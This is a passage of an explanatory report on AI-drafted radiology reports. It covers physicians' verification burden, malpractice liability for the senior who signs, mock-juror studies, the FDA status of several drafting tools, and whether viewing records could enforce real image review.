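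None of these published results describes how seniors experience reviewing reports that juniors have prepared with AI. Juniors may say they have less work while seniors have more, and a department that surveys both groups together could miss that work has shifted from juniors to seniors.

### Chronic disease reports

A small study outside radiology suggests why physicians may not feel they are saving time even when they make few edits. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, had three physicians review 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients were following their treatment. Such reports normally took at least 15 minutes to write by hand. The editing page placed each section of text beside a chart of the relevant data so the physician could check it quickly.

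The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content, and no draft had a safety-critical problem. But they rated the time and effort saved at an average of 4.79 on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant the same as writing by hand. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox", in which physicians have to verify the whole report, however accurate the draft is, because they remain responsible for it.

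The explanation fits the simple model of checking, but the study gives it little support. The study asked physicians about time in a questionnaire and did not record how long their reviews took. The physicians' individual averages were 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38, so one found the drafts more work than writing by hand and another found them slightly less. With only three physicians, the average for all physicians could plausibly be from 3.0 to 6.6.

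The cases were also unusually serious. Fourteen of the 24 were urgent and only two were stable, so the physicians had good reason to check closely. They might have saved time on a more ordinary caseload.

### Who answers for a signed report

In the United States, a radiologist who signs a report is responsible for it under malpractice law, and the standard is the care expected of a competent colleague. The review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that traditional doctrine places liability on clinicians, though AI makes it harder to decide who else should share it. A patient may also be able to sue the software's maker over a defective product, but this doesn't excuse a radiologist who failed to check the draft.

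Under China's Civil Code, a hospital must compensate a harmed patient when its staff are at fault. The patient therefore doesn't need to show whether the junior or the senior radiologist was more to blame, though the hospital has good reason to find out. If a defective medical device caused the harm, the patient can claim against the hospital or the manufacturer.

The duty to check can't pass to the software, partly because doctors who sign a report vouch for what they did. Medicare requires a statement that the attending reviewed the images. If the attending signs it without looking at them, the statement is false, even when every sentence of the report is correct. It would still be false if a second AI system checked the report, though that could make the report more accurate.

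Radiologists are divided about who should be liable when AI causes harm. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Nearly two-thirds of patients in a survey described by AuntMinnie's *Most patients want to know if AI being used for imaging reports* held both the radiologist and the AI accountable for wrong results.

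*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers (ultrasound specialists), recommends that the signer treat AI text as an unverified draft. It advises matching every number to the measured record and every finding to the images, checking sides and units, and confirming any comparison against the earlier report. The review also cites World Health Organization guidance that stresses human verification.

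These rules cover only statements already in the report. The signer also has to search the images for findings it omits, and that search is probably the easiest part of the duty to shorten, because the finished report doesn't show whether it was cut short.

### How mock jurors judge disagreement with AI

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that legal risk may affect which AI errors a radiologist corrects. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical lawsuits over missed abnormalities. In one lawsuit, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

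| What the jurors read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Jurors were much harsher when the AI had been right and the radiologist wrong, but no harsher when both had missed the bleed. On these figures, a senior radiologist who deletes a finding from an AI draft takes a larger legal risk than one who fails to notice that the draft has missed one.

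That could discourage seniors from removing commission errors. Leaving a doubtful nodule in the report may lead to an unnecessary follow-up scan, but deleting one that turns out to be cancer could lead to a lawsuit, with the AI draft as evidence. If seniors deleted less as a result, edits would fall even though the drafts had not improved, and patients would have more tests.

The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a later experiment by the same group on whether the order of reading matters. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on CT that the AI had flagged. The radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI result, in one version, and both before and after seeing it in the other. After the single reading, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% after the double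 reading, a 22-point difference with a margin of error of about 11 points.

The double reading was no more accurate, since the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Jurors seem to have given the radiologist credit for the extra care. This gives radiologists a legal reason to read the images before opening a draft, which may also protect against omissions. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that such changes have costs.

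Real trials include expert witnesses and deliberation, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. Both experiments concerned software that flags a scan, and neither involved a drafted report or a junior. Jurors might judge a senior more harshly for overruling both a junior and the AI, or more leniently for relying on a colleague. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, point out that court-appointed experts determine liability in some legal systems, so the American results may not hold elsewhere.

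### Breakthrough designation and FDA clearance

As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have cleared any software that turns an image into a draft report. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a February review, found no generative language model for clinical reporting among more than 1,000 authorised radiology AI tools. In June, Palmer reported that companies could not sell image-to-text drafting tools until the FDA authorised them. American practices were using them in research studies approved by ethics boards.

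Several companies have instead received a Breakthrough Device Designation. This gives a developer more regular contact with the FDA, flexibility in trial design where appropriate, and priority when it applies for authorisation. It doesn't permit the company to sell the product, and it doesn't mean the FDA has found the product safe and effective. The FDA doesn't usually explain why a device qualified.

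| Product | What it does | Position with the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Cognita Chest X-Ray | Drafts chest radiograph reports | Designated, March 2026 |
| Aidoc First Read | Drafts chest radiograph reports | Designated for four findings, June 2026 |
| Harrison.ai drafting software | Drafts radiology reports | Designated, announced around the end of November 2026 |
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Marks suspected abnormalities | Cleared, September 2026 |

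Cognita's FDA breakthrough device designation was reportedly the first for a generative AI model in radiology (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes First Read's preliminary reports as covering more than 100 findings, but Aidoc states in a footnote that the designation applies to four life-threatening ones. The announcement concerns chest radiographs, so it does not provide regulatory support for the company's later results on CT.

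Harrison.ai's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), describes its software as investigational and neither cleared nor approved. The company adds that only 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. A designation therefore gives little assurance of authorisation, though that share will probably rise as recently designated products finish their trials.

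Like the drafting tools, the DeepHealth product described in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) uses a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose AI model. Its clearance covers detecting and locating abnormalities, so it does not set a precedent for machine-written reports. A drafting tool is harder to validate because a report can include any of thousands of possible findings, each with a location, a severity and perhaps a change since the last scan.

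Software that only condenses a radiologist's own findings may not be regulated as a medical device. Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, reports that non-binding FDA guidance from January 2026 allows this if a professional reviews, revises and finalises the proposed summary. Software that analyses the image itself is still regulated as a device. An impression generator and a full-report generator can therefore be subject to different rules, even if both use the same language model.

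A product called Presto falls between the two. It went on sale in June, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026), and inserts findings from other AI models into a radiologist's template. The FDA's example concerns findings written by a radiologist, so it doesn't settle how the agency would treat text assembled from AI findings, but the senior radiologist has to do the same checking either way.

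### Whether the duty sets a minimum review time

If a senior radiologist has to examine the images whatever the draft contains, the draft can save time only on the text. Suppose a review takes 60 seconds, 45 of them spent on the images. A perfect draft could save at most 15 seconds, unless it also helped the senior read the images faster.

Harrison.ai reports that drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot reader study. If work on the text took up less than 49% of the readers' time without drafts, they must have spent less time examining the images when they had drafts. The company's announcement doesn't give separate times for text and images, so readers of it can't tell whether this happened.

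The legal duty by itself guarantees only that the senior radiologist claims to have checked. Signing takes a second, and the standard statement that a doctor reviewed the images is the same whether the doctor searched them for two minutes or glanced at them. Hospital nurses often complied with a double-checking rule without checking independently, and radiologists under similar pressure could do the same. Fear of a lawsuit may slow some seniors down, but any single report is unlikely to lead to one, while the pressure to clear the queue is constant.

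Viewing records could help hospitals enforce a minimum standard for CT review. At 20 images a second, scrolling through a 300-image scan takes 15 seconds, and going through it once for the lungs and once for the soft tissues takes 30. A senior who signed the report ten seconds after opening the scan could not have reviewed it completely. A hospital could look for such cases without setting a minimum viewing time, which a senior could meet by leaving the scan open on the screen.

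This would work much less well for radiographs, where the whole image appears at once. A record that the senior radiologist displayed a radiograph for 12 seconds can't show whether they spent that time looking at the lungs or reading the draft.
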